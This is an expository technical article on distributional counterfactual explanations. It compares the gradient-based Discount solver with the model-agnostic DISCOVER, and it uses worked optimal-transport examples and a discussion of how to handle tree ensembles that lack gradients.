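# Gradient-based and model-agnostic search for distributional counterfactual explanations

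## The problem: changing a population to reach a target output distribution

A counterfactual explanation describes how the input to a model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. It is among the most common ways of explaining an automated decision, largely because people can follow it without knowing how the model works internally. Most counterfactual explanations concern a single input, such as one loan applicant or one patient. A distributional counterfactual explanation describes how a whole population of inputs would have to change, as little as possible, for the model's outputs to follow a target distribution chosen in advance.

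*Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (You, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets out this problem and solves it with Discount, which follows the model's gradients. *DISCOVER* (Gu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem with a different solver, also named DISCOVER, which proposes many edited populations, runs the model on them and keeps the best. Both solvers minimise the same quantity. The papers share four authors, so they are not independent evidence for each other.

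### From one loan applicant to a population

Suppose a lender's model turns down an applicant. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) suggest that the lender could tell the applicant that they earn £30,000 a year and that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Many different changes could have secured the same loan, so Wachter et al. prefer the explanation that requires the smallest change to the applicant's data.

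Finding it is a minimisation problem. Write x′ for the applicant's actual data, x for an edited version, b for the model and y* for the wanted score. Wachter and colleagues leave the model alone and search for the x that makes

λ · (b(x) − y*)² + d(x, x′)

as small as possible. The first term is the miss on the output, and d is some measure of how far the edited data lie from the real data. They raise the weight λ step by step until the output comes close enough to the wanted score.

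The result describes how the model responds to changed inputs and does not guarantee the same outcome when people make those changes in practice. For example, an applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also shorten their time with their current employer, which may lower their score.

You et al. motivate the population version with a retailer whose model predicts each customer's spending from the discount they receive and the products the retailer recommends. The predictions for all customers form a distribution, and the retailer would prefer a different one, perhaps with fewer low spenders. The question is how discounts and recommendations across the population would have to change for the model to predict that distribution. The answer could guide a change in pricing or help check whether the model has learned anything sensible about customers. For either use, the new pattern of discounts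 and recommendations should resemble the current one, since a retailer can't act on a plan that changes everything it does now.

Nothing stops the retailer from running the single-input search once per customer and pooling the answers. The pooled result can have the wrong shape on both sides, though, and an experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how, although they ran it for another purpose. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades, on a scale where 0 is average, from a student's earlier grades, race and score on the LSAT entrance exam. For five students with predictions of 0.17, 0.54, −0.77, −0.83 and −0.57, they asked what would have to change for the prediction to be 0. With the distance function they recommend, the answers left earlier grades alone and set the exam scores to 34.0, 32.4, 33.5, 35.8 and 34.9. (Two answers also changed the student's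 race from black to white, which exposed a bias in the model.)

Each answer is reasonable for the individual student, but all five students now have the same prediction, 0. Their exam scores used to range from 18.3 to 48.0 and now range only from 32.4 to 35.8, though the average has barely changed, from 32.4 to 34.1.

An analyst could instead give each person a separate target, chosen so that the targets together make up the wanted distribution. The analyst then has to decide who gets which target, and a poor assignment makes the edits larger than necessary. Each search would also still minimise the change to one row, with no term for the distribution of the edited rows as a whole. Gu and colleagues object that methods that organise edits across a group, such as AReS and GLOBE, also have objectives that concern individual edits and do not directly optimise the shape of the output distribution.

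Like a counterfactual for a single applicant, a counterfactual for a population describes the model. You et al. give an example from German loan records, where the model's predicted risk for younger borrowers fell as the amount borrowed rose. They trace this to the training data, in which many people aged 20 to 30 had taken small loans and were labeled high-risk because of their age. The model had learned to associate small loans with high risk, so the result is not a reason to lend young people more money.

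### Gradients, and models without useful ones

A search for a better input needs a way to choose what to try next. The gradient of a model at a given input lists how fast the output changes with each feature, such as per extra pound of income or per extra year in a job. A differentiable model, such as a neural network built from smooth functions, has a gradient at every input, so a search can compute it and step in the direction that improves the output fastest. Wachter and colleagues searched this way using Adam, an optimiser normally used to train neural networks.

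A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree passes the input through a series of threshold tests, such as whether income is above £40,000, until it reaches a stored number. The ensemble's output is therefore constant between thresholds and jumps at each one, so its gradient is zero between thresholds and undefined at the jumps. If the only threshold that matters is £40,000, the gradient for an applicant earning £30,000 is zero, even though an income of £45,000 would reverse the decision.

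This matters because many models of tabular data (data in rows and columns) are tree ensembles, such as random forests and the models built by XGBoost and LightGBM. Gu and colleagues point out that tree methods remain hard to outperform on tables that mix numbers with categories or have missing values. They add that preprocessing can cause the same problem for a differentiable model. If a pipeline sorts ages into bands before a neural network receives them, the pipeline as a whole has no useful gradient with respect to age.

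### How far a set of outputs lies from its target

Solving the problem requires measuring how far the model's outputs are from the target distribution. You et al. use the squared Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory. De Lara, González-Sanz et al. (2024), in *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, picture two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place in one pile to each place in the other. Each plan has a total, found by multiplying the amount of sand in each move by the squared distance it travels and adding the results. The squared Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any plan can achieve.

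(De Lara and colleagues put transport to another use. They match two groups that both exist, such as men and women, in order to say what a given man's data would be had he been a woman. In the retail problem the edited population does not exist until a search builds it, and transport serves only to measure distances.)

With two samples of n points each, every point carries weight 1/n, and a plan is an n × n table of weights in which each row and column adds up to 1/n. A plan may split a point's weight among several destinations, but at least one optimal plan is always a one-to-one matching. *Exact Optimal Transport by Matching* (Kamenetsky, 2026), which an AI agent wrote under Kamenetsky's direction, includes the textbook proof of this result.

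When the points are single numbers, that matching is easy to find by sorting both samples and pairing them in order, from lowest to highest. With two outputs a ≤ b and two targets c ≤ d, pairing in order gives a total squared distance of (a − c)² + (b − d)², and crossing the pairs gives (a − d)² + (b − c)². The crossed total is larger by 2(b − a)(d − c), which is never negative. So undoing a crossing never raises the total, and undoing all of them leaves the sorted matching.

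Suppose the model predicts customers' spending on a scale from 0 to 1, and its outputs for four customers are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. The retailer wants the outputs to be 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8.

| Customer | Model output | Matched target | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.30. Each customer has weight 1/4, so the output distance is 0.075. Sending customer 1 to 0.8 and customer 3 to 0.6 instead would raise the total to 0.42 and the average to 0.105.

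Sorting has an equivalent in terms of quantiles. The quantile function F⁻¹(q) of a distribution gives the value below which a fraction q of the distribution lies, so F⁻¹(0.5) is the median. The squared Wasserstein distance between outputs y and target y* is

W²(y, y*) = ∫₀¹ ( F_y⁻¹(q) − F_y*⁻¹(q) )² dq,

the squared gap between corresponding quantiles, averaged over all levels q. With four customers both quantile functions are staircases with steps a quarter wide, and the integral comes to the same 0.075. The quantile form also covers targets that are not a list of n numbers. A target with half its weight at 0.6 and half at 0.8 gives 0.075 again. So the retailer can describe the wanted distribution by a smooth curve, as You and colleagues did for the German loan records, where they generated the target from a Beta distribution standing for very low-risk customers.

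A simpler objective would compare only the averages. The four outputs have a mean of 0.45 and the targets a mean of 0.70, so any edit that raises the output mean to 0.70 would meet this objective, even though the resulting populations could be very different.

| Outputs after editing | Mean | Output distance to the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 (no edit) | 0.45 | 0.0750 |
| 0.45, 0.65, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.0125 |
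| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.0100 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.0400 |
| 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.1200 |

The last population has the right mean, but it is further from the target than the unedited customers are because one customer's predicted spending has fallen to zero. The squared Wasserstein distance equals the squared gap between the means plus the squared distance between the two samples after they are shifted to a common mean. For the unedited customers, these terms are 0.0625 and 0.0125.

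### How far an edited table lies from the original

The input side also needs a distance, but its rows can't simply be sorted because they have several features and therefore no natural order. Finding the optimal transport plan between two sets of m such points takes a number of operations that grows like m³ log m in the worst case, compared with m log m for sorting, according to *Sliced-Wasserstein Estimation with Spherical Harmonics as Control Variates* (2024).

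The sliced Wasserstein distance gets round this by reducing the comparison to one dimension many times over. Nguyen (2025), in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, traces the idea to work in computer graphics in 2011. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Pick a random direction θ, which amounts to a random set of weights on the features, scaled so that their squares add up to 1.
2. Replace every row of both tables by its weighted sum θᵀx, a single number.
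3. Sort the two lists of numbers and compute the one-dimensional squared distance.
4. Repeat for N directions and average.

Speed is a weaker reason for slicing when samples are small. Kamenetsky's exact matching took 0.01 seconds for 500 points in the plane, and Gu et al. work with only 50 rows at a time, although a search has to repeat the calculation at every step. You et al. also give statistical reasons for slicing. The error from a finite sample shrinks at the one-dimensional rate regardless of the number of features, confidence intervals are available, and each slice can still be interpreted in terms of quantiles.

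In this example, each of the four customers has a discount rate and a recommendation intensity, both between 0 and 1: (0.1, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The model adds the discount rate to half the recommendation intensity, which yields the outputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7. We now raise customer 1's discount rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and compare the original and changed tables along three directions.

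Along the discount axis, the sorted values go from 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0, and the squared distance is 0.005. Along the recommendation axis nothing has changed, so the distance is 0. Along the direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8, customer 1's value rises from 0.22 to 0.34 and stays the lowest of the four, for a squared distance of 0.0036. The average of the three is about 0.0029. (Real runs draw their directions at random; three chosen by hand keep the arithmetic short.)

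Customer 1 moved by 0.2 on the discount axis, but the distance measures two shifts of 0.1 because it compares the table as a distribution and ignores which customer holds which row. If customers 1 and 4 swapped all their features, the input distance would be exactly 0. This is the right behaviour for a question about the pattern of discounts, but it could leave out most of what matters for a plan that has to treat named people in particular ways.

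Three further properties affect how to read an input distance.

The sliced distance never exceeds the full Wasserstein distance (*Towards Understanding Gradient Dynamics of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance via Critical Point Analysis*, 2025), and it can be far smaller. If every row shifts by the same vector v, the full squared distance is |v|², while the squared sliced distance, averaged over all directions, is |v|² divided by the number of features. With 20 features, it is a twentieth of the full value. An input distance of 0.05 can therefore represent quite different amounts of change in two datasets with different numbers of features.

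Units also matter, because a weighted sum of raw features depends mostly on whichever features have the largest numbers. Wachter and colleagues had a similar problem in their law school experiment when they used plain squared distances. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so large changes to them added little to the distance, and one counterfactual raised a student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation brought the grades back within a believable range.

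Finally, an analyst can inspect the transport plans, but with some care. You and colleagues plot the plans for a sample from a heart-disease dataset. Most of the weight in the input plan lies on the diagonal, so the optimal matching pairs most edited rows with their original rows. The diagonal is fainter in the output plan, which they take as a sign that the ranking of people by risk has changed. That interpretation is doubtful because the output plan, as they define it, matches edited outputs to points of the target distribution, and the numbering of those points is arbitrary unless they are listed in the same order as the people.

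### The objective

You (2025), in the conference slides for *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, puts the two distances together in one line. In words and then in symbols, the quantity to minimise is

Q = (1 − η) · input distance + η · output distance

Q = (1 − η) · SW²(x, x′) + η · W²(b(x), y*)

Here x′ is the factual sample, x is the edited one, b(x) is the model's outputs on the edited rows, and y* is the target output distribution. The trade-off weight η lies between 0 and 1, and both solvers adjust it during the search. They accept a result only if statistical bounds on both distances stay under user-set limits.

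We can compare three options for the four customers: leaving everyone alone, raising customer 1's discount by 0.2, or raising the four discounts by 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 so that the outputs match the target exactly. The input distances use the same three directions as before.

| Edit | Input distance | Output distance | Q at η = 0.2 | Q at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0750 | 0.0150 | 0.0375 |
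| Customer 1 only | 0.0029 | 0.0450 | 0.0113 | 0.0239 |
| All four, exact match | 0.0307 | 0 | 0.0245 | 0.0153 |

At η = 0.5 the exact match is best, but at η = 0.2 the single edit is best, and reaching the target exactly is worse than doing nothing. The meaning of "as little as possible" therefore depends on the choice of η, or of the limits that determine it.

The search must find the entire edited table of n rows by d features, and all of its values can change together. For one applicant with three features, that means finding three numbers. In one heart-disease experiment, You and colleagues edit the age, weight and height of 100 people, so the search must find 300. People can't change their height on request, so the result describes the model rather than changes they could make. The rows can't be solved separately because the target for each row depends on where its output falls among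 the other 99, so the best edit to one row depends on the edits to the rest.

If n is 1, the objective reduces to the single-applicant search. With one output and one target, the output distance is (b(x) − y*)². The input distance, averaged over all directions, is the squared length of the edit divided by d. Dividing Q by 1 − η then gives the formula of Wachter and colleagues, with λ = η/(1 − η) and a squared distance for d(x, x′). For example, an η of 0.9 corresponds to a λ of 9.

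Gu and colleagues include a factor of 1/N in the input term, which sums over the N directions, while You and colleagues leave it out. Taken literally, the plain sum makes the input term N times larger, so the same η would mean something different in the two papers. The sliced distance is defined as an average, which requires the 1/N, so the version of Gu and colleagues is the one to use.

Q can also have several good answers, and an explanation shows only one of them. The four customers would reach the target just as well if the retailer left discounts alone and raised each recommendation intensity by twice as much, although the input distance would be larger. You et al. show something similar with blood pressure readings. They started from one factual sample, allowed different amounts of input change, and obtained four edited populations with different features but nearly the same predictions.

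### Splitting the objective into row scores

Q is a property of the whole population, but once the transport plans are in hand it breaks up into one contribution per row. Gu and colleagues state this as Proposition 3.1 of their paper. Let ν_ij be the weight that the output plan sends from row i to target point j, and let μ_ij^(k) be the corresponding weight on the input side for direction θ_k. Define

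output score of row i = Σ_j (b(x_i) − y*_j)² ν_ij

input score of row i = (1/N) Σ_k Σ_j (θ_kᵀx_i − θ_kᵀx′_j)² μ_ij^(k)

row score q_i = (1 − η) · input score + η · output score.

With the plans fixed, the row scores add up to exactly Q, because both distances are sums over pairs (i, j) and grouping their terms by i gives the scores.

In the four-customer example, each matched pair has weight 1/4, so the output scores are 0.16/4 = 0.04, 0.04/4 = 0.01, 0.09/4 = 0.0225 and 0.01/4 = 0.0025, which add up to 0.075. Customer 1 accounts for just over half of the output distance, and customers 1 and 3 together account for five-sixths. Before any edit, the input scores are all zero, so the row ranking depends only on the output gaps.

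DISCOVER uses these scores to choose which rows to edit. Gu and colleagues support that choice by arguing that a few influential rows often drive the shift of a whole population. The proposition doesn't establish this, because any sum splits into its terms, whether two of them dominate or all are equal. How concentrated the scores are has to be measured on each dataset.

The condition that the plans stay fixed is restrictive. Suppose an edit raises customer 1's output from 0.2 to 0.9. Under the old plan, customer 1 is still paired with 0.6, and the output distance is 0.0575. But customer 1 now has the highest output, so sorting again pairs 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, which lowers the distance to 0.0175. Customer 3's score falls from 0.0225 to 0.0025, even though its row did not change, because it is now paired with the nearer target of 0.6. In general, the old plan gives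 an upper bound on the new distance, because the best plan for the new outputs cannot give a larger one.

The same happens on the input side. In the earlier example, raising customer 1's discount from 0.1 to 0.3 left customer 2 with the lowest discount, 0.2. The plan along the discount axis therefore paired that 0.2 with the old minimum of 0.1, so customer 2's row got a positive input score even though it hadn't changed.

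A high score is also a poor guide to whether an edit would help, because it measures how much of the current discrepancy falls on a row, while the benefit of an edit depends on how the model responds. Customer 1 might be on a wide flat step of a tree ensemble, where no modest change in discount affects the output, while a small change to customer 3 crosses a threshold and closes most of the gap. We can compute the scores from the model's current outputs and the two plans, but to find out which edits work we need either the model's gradient or further runs of the model on edited rows.

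## Gradient descent on the whole population

Discount works out how the objective Q would change if each feature of each row moved slightly. It then moves every row a short way in the direction that lowers Q, and repeats.

### One iteration of Discount

The search has two sets of unknowns: the edited rows, and the transport plans that match them to their targets. Each set is easy to handle while the other stays fixed. With the rows fixed, sorting gives the best plans. With the plans fixed, Q is a weighted sum of squared gaps and has a gradient wherever the model has one. You, Cao and colleagues therefore alternate between the two, a scheme that goes by the name of block coordinate descent:

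1. Start near the factual sample, from a copy with a little random noise.
2. Run the model on the current rows and sort the outputs against the target. For each random direction, sort the projected rows against the projected factual rows. The sorted pairs are the transport plans.
3. Update the trade-off weight η from statistical bounds on the two distances (a later section gives the rule).
4. Hold the plans and η fixed, compute the gradient of Q for every feature of every row, and subtract τ times that gradient, where τ is the step size.
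5. Go back to step 2 until the rows stop changing.

The paper states all this for rows on a manifold, a space that may be curved. A table of numbers lies in ordinary flat space, where step 4 is plain subtraction. The update appears in this form in *Counterfactual Explainers*, the documentation of COLA, a Python library that includes a version of Discount. That version accepts only models built in PyTorch, which computes gradients automatically. By default, it uses ten random directions and runs for at most 100 iterations.

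### The gradient for one row

With the output plan ν fixed, the output distance is the sum of the rows' output scores, and only row i's own score contains x_i. The chain rule gives the gradient of that score as

Σ_j 2 (b(x_i) − y*_j) ν_ij · ∇b(x_i).

When there are as many targets as rows, ν_ij is 1/n for the matched target and 0 for the others, so the sum reduces to

output gradient for row i = (2/n) · (b(x_i) − matched target) · ∇b(x_i).

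If a plan splits a row between several targets, their weighted average takes the place of the matched target.

The 2 comes from differentiating a square, and the 1/n is the row's share of the population. In a sample of 100 rows, each row's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be if the row were alone, so the step size must be larger to compensate. The middle factor is the gap between the row's output and its target. It is negative when the output is too low, so subtracting the gradient raises the output. The last factor, ∇b(x_i), is the model's gradient, which measures its sensitivity to each feature and determines which features move. A feature with no local effect on the output has an entry of zero and moves only if the input distance moves it.

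The derivation treats the plan as fixed even though the best plan depends on the rows. This is valid as long as no two outputs are tied, because a small enough change to the rows then doesn't change the ranking of the outputs. The same matching remains best, so the gradient with the plan fixed is the true gradient of the distance.

The same four customers can show how the factors interact. The earlier model was linear, so every customer had the same sensitivity. Here the model is instead a logistic function of a single feature, b(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The customers' outputs are still 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so their feature values are about −1.39, −0.41, 0 and 0.85. Their matched targets are still 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. The slope of the logistic function is b(1 − b), which is largest at an output of 0.5.

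| Row | Gap | Slope | Output gradient | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.16 | −0.0320 | 0.0400 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.24 | −0.0240 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.25 | −0.0375 | 0.0225 |
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.21 | −0.0105 | 0.0025 |

Row 1 has the largest score, but row 3 has the largest gradient. The score depends only on the gap, while the gradient weights the gap by the model's sensitivity, which is higher at row 3. The two rankings would have agreed under the linear model.

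With η at 1 and a step size of 4, the feature values rise by 0.128, 0.096, 0.150 and 0.042. The outputs become roughly 0.221, 0.423, 0.537 and 0.709, and the output distance falls from 0.0750 to 0.0630.

The input distance has a gradient too, which pulls each row back towards the factual sample. With N directions it is

input gradient for row i = (2/(nN)) Σ_k (θ_kᵀx_i − matched value in direction k) · θ_k.

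This is zero at the factual sample, so nothing opposes the output gradient at first, but the pull grows with distance. In the one-feature example, row 3 stops where η times its gap times its slope balances (1 − η) times the distance it has moved. At η = 0.5 it stops almost immediately, at an output of 0.518. At η = 0.9 the output reaches 0.604, well short of 0.8.

Units affect the gradient as well as the distances. If a lender records income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds, the slope per unit is 1,000 times smaller, and the same change in income spans 1,000 times as many units. With the same step size, each update then changes income by a millionth as much. You and colleagues avoid this by standardising each numerical feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

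### What the convergence theorem guarantees

You and colleagues prove that the gradient becomes small somewhere along the run. Over iterations 0 to T,

smallest gradient norm ≤ C · √( (starting input distance + starting output distance + Δ) / (T + 1) ).

The norm is the length of the gradient. C depends on how sharply the gradient can change, and Δ is zero under one of the two schedules for η and another constant under the other. The bound shrinks like 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many iterations.

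The rate comes from a standard argument. Suppose the gradient changes by at most a constant L̃ times the distance moved, and the step size is 1/L̃. Then each step lowers Q by at least the squared gradient norm divided by 2L̃. Q starts at a finite value and can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of steps can have a large gradient. You et al. take a version of this argument from Peng and Vidal's work on block coordinate descent and extend it to an η that changes during the run.

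The proof for the schedule that picks η from a finite list contains a questionable step. It assumes that the input distance and the output distance both fall because Q falls. But the search starts next to the factual sample, where the input distance is close to zero, so that distance has to rise for the population to change much. The proof seems repairable. Each switch of η changes Q by a bounded amount, so a finite list of switches adds only a constant to the bound, and the 1/√T rate still holds. The proof for the other schedule already uses a similar argument.

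The assumptions are more of a restriction. Q must be continuously differentiable with a gradient that changes at a limited rate, and the rows must stay in a compact (closed and bounded) space. A network of logistic units meets the first condition, but a network of ReLU units, which output max(0, z), does not, because each unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to ReLU networks, although gradient descent often works well on them.

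Choosing the step size is also difficult. L̃ is hard to calculate for a trained neural network, so in practice the step size is a guess. You's conference slides describe the update as stochastic gradient descent, and COLA uses either that or Adam, with a default learning rate of 0.05. The theorem doesn't cover Adam or steps with a noisy gradient.

Even when the assumptions hold, the theorem bounds only the smallest gradient in the whole run, and the solver may return the population from a different iteration. The gradient can also be small where the output distance is still above the user's limit, so the search can satisfy the theorem and still settle on an unacceptable result. You et al. plot a more encouraging run, for a neural network on the heart-disease data, which met the output limit at iteration 57 and settled within about 150 iterations.

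The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the best population. Suppose customer A has an output of 0.5 that is easy to change, and customer B has an output of 0.65 but sits on a flat part of the model, where small edits have no effect. The targets are 0.6 and 0.8. Sorting pairs A with 0.6 and B with 0.8, so gradient descent raises A's output to 0.6 and stops, leaving an output distance of 0.01125. If A's output went on to 0.8, B would be paired with 0.6 and the distance would be 0.00125, nine times smaller. Gradient descent with small steps never gets there, because A's output would have to pass B's, and the distance rises to 0.0125 on the way.

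### Where the gradient misleads

Customer B's problem is common in classifiers. A logistic output flattens out near 0 and 1, so the rows furthest from the target can be the slowest to move. In a sample of four, a row with an output of 0.01 and a target of 0.8 has a gap of −0.79, more than two and a half times that of row 3 in the earlier table. But its slope is only 0.0099, so its gradient is −0.0039, about a tenth of row 3's.

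If the target is 1 for everyone, the size of a row's gradient is proportional to b(1 − b)², where b is the model's output for that row. This peaks at an output of 1/3 and is 15 times smaller at 0.01. Adam compensates for some of this because it divides each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a row with a tiny but steady gradient still moves. Matching log-odds instead of probabilities also helps, since log-odds don't flatten out, but it changes the output distance and therefore what "close to the target" means.

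Like a tree ensemble, a classifier that returns only the label 0 or 1 has a gradient of zero for almost every row, however far its output is from the target. In two of their experiments, on home-equity credit records (HELOC) and criminal reoffending records (COMPAS), You and colleagues start from rows that the model labels 0, set a target of 1 for all of them, and count the share whose label changes. A gradient search can't work on that count directly, so it has to follow the score behind the label. A row with a score of 0.51 has already changed its label, but the search keeps editing it because the score is still 0.49 below the target.

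A target of 1 for every row also removes the need for matching on the output side, because a row's gap is the same whichever target it is paired with. The output distance is then the average squared difference between each row's output and 1. COLA uses this kind of target by default, with every row predicted in the opposite class. With such a target, only the input distance couples the rows.

With more varied targets, the matches can switch during the search. If a row with a target of 0.6 and another with a target of 0.8 meet at an output of 0.56, and the first overtakes the second, they exchange targets. The first row's gap jumps from −0.04 to −0.24, and the push on it becomes six times stronger. Solving the plans again never raises the distance, so the switch does not directly worsen Q. But it makes the path less predictable, especially for an optimiser like Adam that averages over past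 gradients. The input side has a separate matching for every direction, so it has many more chances to switch.

Categorical features cause a different problem, because a gradient step treats them as continuous numbers. You et al. encode categories in one of two ways. Label encoding assigns a number to each category, such as 0 for renting, 1 for owning and 2 for living rent-free, which puts the categories in an order they may not have. One-hot encoding gives each category its own column of zeros and ones. With either encoding, a small step produces a value such as 0.4, which matches no category.

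Gradient descent can report a small distance for a population that could not exist, because it can give a categorical feature a value between two categories. For example, suppose a model codes renters as 0 and owners as 1, with log-odds of −1 and 1 and therefore outputs of 0.27 and 0.73. If a renter's matched target is 0.45, the search can reach it exactly with a code of 0.40. Rounding that code to the nearest category undoes the edit and returns the output to 0.27. Both distances therefore need to be recomputed after rounding.

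You et al. found no significant difference in performance between the two encodings. Neither their description of the preprocessing nor COLA's documentation gives a rule for converting the results back into categories. Numerical features can similarly leave their valid range. COLA lets users choose which columns Discount may change. It lists no setting for limiting the values in those columns, although it lists one for DiCE, which explains one input at a time.

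COLA's default of ten random directions can also affect the gradient. In a table with more than ten columns, there is always some combination of features that none of the ten directions detects, so moving rows along it leaves the measured input distance unchanged. If a run keeps the same ten directions throughout, the output gradient can move rows that way without the input distance counteracting it. Drawing new directions at each step prevents this but makes the gradient noisy.

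The other default is trimming, which limits the influence of outliers. COLA's distance formula leaves out the lowest and highest 15% of each distribution. An implementation that takes the gradient of this trimmed distance gives no output gradient to the rows at either end. For the retailer, those rows would include the low spenders who prompted the exercise. It is safer to compute the gradient from the full distance and trim only when checking the result.

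### Objections to moving every row at once

Gu and colleagues argue that gradient descent is a poor fit for this problem even when the model is differentiable. They describe the objective as highly non-convex, meaning it can have many separate low points, and warn that its gradients can be unstable, noisy or misleading. The two-customer example supports the claim of non-convexity. But DISCOVER minimises the same Q, so any advantage must come from how it searches. A user of Discount could also run it several times with different starting noise and keep the best result.

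The case is weaker on noise. The gradient is exact when the plans and directions are fixed, and noise enters only if the directions change between steps. Gu and colleagues do not measure how unstable the gradients are.

Their more basic complaint is that gradient solvers "treat all samples symmetrically" and so fail to exploit the few influential rows that often drive the shift. The four-row example contradicts this if it means that all rows move equally. Every row follows the same formula, but row 3's gradient is 3.6 times that of row 4. For a small step, the fall in output distance is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients, and rows 1 and 3 supply 78% of that sum. Gradient descent therefore already makes its largest edits to the rows where they reduce the distance fastest. In this example it also ranks the rows better than the row scores do, since row 3 offers the quickest improvement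 but the scores put row 1 first.

The complaint is more accurate for Adam. On the first step, Adam divides each gradient by its size, which leaves only the sign, so all four rows would rise by the learning rate of 0.05. Later steps differ more between rows, but Adam still evens out much of the variation.

Discount also doesn't limit how many rows it edits. Any row with a gap and a nonzero slope moves at least a little, so a run on 100 people may well change nearly all of them. An analyst who wants to identify which ten customers matter, or who has to pay for each change, would need to add such a limit.

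Gu and colleagues also suggest that updating all rows at once makes the search less stable. Their evidence comes from DISCOVER, which ran smoothly on COMPAS when it edited 3 rows per iteration but fluctuated when it edited 10. Those edits were partly random, so editing more rows made it more likely that some would be bad. The result doesn't carry over to Discount, which uses the gradient to determine the direction in which each row moves.

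## Substitutes for a missing gradient

Discount multiplies each row's gap by the model's gradient at that row. In a tree ensemble, that gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the search needs a substitute.

### Why the gradient of a tree ensemble is zero

The threshold tests in a decision tree lead each row to one leaf, which stores the tree's output. As a formula, that output is

T(x) = Σ over leaves of (leaf value) × (product of the tests on the path to that leaf),

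where a test counts as 1 if the row passes it and 0 if it fails. Between thresholds, a small change to a feature alters none of the tests, so the derivative is zero. Adding hundreds of trees together makes a staircase with more and smaller steps, but each step is still flat.

Suppose a retailer's model has a single split, predicting spending of 0.2 for customers with a discount rate of up to 0.5 and 0.8 for customers above that. A customer with a discount rate of 0.3 and a matched target of 0.6 has a gap of −0.4, but the model's derivative there is 0, so the output gradient is (2/n) · (−0.4) · 0 = 0. The input gradient still works because it doesn't involve the model, but it only pulls rows back towards the factual sample. On this model, the Discount algorithm would do little more than remove the noise it started with.

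The methods below all come from work on explaining single predictions, and none of the studies discussed here tests any of them on the output distance of a population. Gu and colleagues come closest by comparing DISCOVER with MAPOCAM, a branch-and-bound search that needs no gradient, but MAPOCAM also explains single predictions, and the comparison covers only a support vector machine and a neural network. They report no results for Discount on tree ensembles, although they could have run it on a smoothed or copied version of the model. The population versions below are therefore derivations rather than measured results.

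### Smoothing the splits

Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, replace each yes-or-no test with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. For the test x > θ, the replacement is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−σ(x − θ))),

where σ is the sharpness. It equals one half at the threshold and approaches 0 or 1 on either side. A row now goes partly down both branches, and the tree's output is an average of its leaf values, weighted by the product of the sigmoids along each path. For classifiers, Lucic and colleagues also replace the vote between classes with a smooth version that has its own sharpness setting, τ. Building the smoothed model requires every threshold and leaf value, so the analyst needs the model itself and not just its outputs.

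The choice of σ is a compromise between a useful slope and an accurate output. For the customer with a discount of 0.3, whose true output is 0.2, smoothing gives:

| Sharpness σ | Smoothed output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.361 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.211 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.200 | 0.0000001 |

At σ = 100 the output is almost exactly right, but the slope is nearly zero. The slope at a given distance from the threshold is largest when σ is about 1.54 divided by that distance. This gives σ = 7.7 for this customer and σ = 77 for one with a discount of 0.48, so no single σ suits a whole population.

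Lucic and colleagues tested FOCUS on four datasets, with decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. They scaled all features to between 0 and 1 and dropped the categorical ones. Compared with Feature Tweaking, an earlier method that moves a row into a leaf with the other label, FOCUS found closer counterfactuals on average in 20 of 36 settings and more distant ones in 8, with no significant difference in the rest. It also found a valid counterfactual for every row, in part because they had used that as one criterion for choosing σ, τ and the other settings.

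The smoothed models were often inaccurate, agreeing with the originals on 70% to 95% of labels. FOCUS can tolerate this because it uses the smoothed model only to choose the direction in which to move a row. It keeps moving the row as long as the original ensemble gives it the old label.

An output distance is more sensitive to smoothing error, because it depends on the size of each output. Suppose the customer's matched target is 0.25 and σ is 5. The true output of 0.2 is slightly too low, but the smoothed output of 0.361 is too high. Without the input distance, gradient descent on the smoothed model would cut the discount from 0.3 to 0.02, where the smoothed output is exactly 0.25. The true output would still be 0.2, no closer to the target.

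The remedy is to divide the work as FOCUS does. The original model supplies the outputs, and therefore the gaps and the matching, while the smoothed model supplies only the slope:

output gradient for row i = (2/n) · (original output − matched target) · smoothed slope.

This pushes the customer's discount up, which is the right direction. But the true output can only be 0.2 or 0.8, so once the discount passes 0.5, the gap changes sign and the gradient pushes the discount back down. The rows may never settle, so the search should keep the best population it has visited, as measured on the original model.

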